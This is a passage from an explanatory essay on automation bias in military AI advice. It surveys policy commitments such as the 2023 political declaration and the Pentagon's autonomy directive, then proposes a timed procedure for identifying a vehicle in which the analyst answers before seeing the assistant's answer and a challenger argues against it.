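The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) asks states to train personnel who use military AI or approve its use. The training should help them understand what the systems can and can't do, and reduce the risk of automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. It is a political commitment, not a treaty, so it imposes no legal duty on states or individual officers.

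A UN group of government experts discusses lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's provisional text of May 2025 calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This is broader than the declaration because it could cover software and procedures as well as training. Kahn and colleagues still described the text as provisional in May 2026, and a provisional text is not binding. Even if it became binding, states could still argue about how much is possible. The text is also about autonomous weapons, so it might not apply to an assistant that only gives advice.

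The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It binds the department's developers and commanders, but it applies to weapons rather than chat assistants and sets no minimum time for checking a recommendation.

Individual commands can be stricter. Army Cyber Command currently keeps a human in the loop for all its AI agents' work, but Lieutenant General Eubank said in October 2026 that his headquarters reconsiders daily and weekly what the agents may do on their own (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*).

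Bode (2025) warns in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that a person at the end of the process may provide only the appearance of control. Rules about final approval also draw attention away from earlier steps, such as preparing the data. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds could satisfy a rule that requires human approval. Inspectors could learn more if the rule required a log of the officer's first answer and a record of testing under the conditions in question.

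### A procedure for a two-minute identification

The procedure below is a proposal that no army has tested in this form. Suppose the commander gives the analyst two minutes to identify the truck. Before the shift, the headquarters has trained her with realistic failures, chosen a challenger and given him a separate source of information.

| Time | Analyst | Challenger | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
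| 0–45 seconds | Watches the video and logs "tanker, 70 percent sure" | Studies a radar track and logs his own answer | Analyses the video without displaying an answer |
| 45–55 seconds | Reads the assistant's answer | Reads both answers | Displays "launcher", its confidence and the wheel spacing it measured |
| 55–95 seconds | Checks the wheel spacing on the video | States the best evidence against "launcher" | Displays its test record for farm vehicles in low sun |
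| 95–120 seconds | Logs a final answer and reports any disagreement | Reports whether he agrees | – |

The assistant's test record could change which answer she should favour. Suppose she identifies 80 percent of vehicles correctly, while the assistant identifies 90 percent correctly overall but only 60 percent of farm vehicles in low sun. When they disagree, the assistant's overall record supports its answer, "launcher", but its record on farm vehicles in low sun supports hers, "tanker". She has no time to work out the odds, so the software should calculate and display them.

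If shadows hide the wheels, she should tell the commander, "I think it's a tanker, 70 percent. The assistant identified a launcher, and we couldn't settle it." The commander should decide in advance how to handle such disagreements. If the truck poses no immediate threat, he could hold fire and keep the drone overhead. If it is raising a missile, he may have to act on weaker evidence.

She has time to answer before seeing the assistant's answer, since answering first added only about 14 seconds in the alien puzzles. A separate 30-second delay would use a quarter of the available time for little benefit, because the assistant already hides its answer while she looks. Giving advice only on request would also fit the time limit, but she might not ask when she is confident and wrong, so the assistant should display its answer automatically.

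She has no time for a long explanation, a debate or a full written justification, but she would have time to select a reason with one click. The form should require a reason whether she accepts or rejects the advice, so that neither choice is easier. She may still stick to her own answer too readily. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study by Cao and colleagues in which people usually relied less on AI advice when they had less time to reconsider their first answer.

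If no challenger is available, she can still answer first and check the wheels. Even with a challenger, nothing in the procedure prompts her to look again when everyone makes the same mistake. To catch such mistakes, the headquarters would have to check a random sample of trucks afterwards, including some on which everyone agreed.
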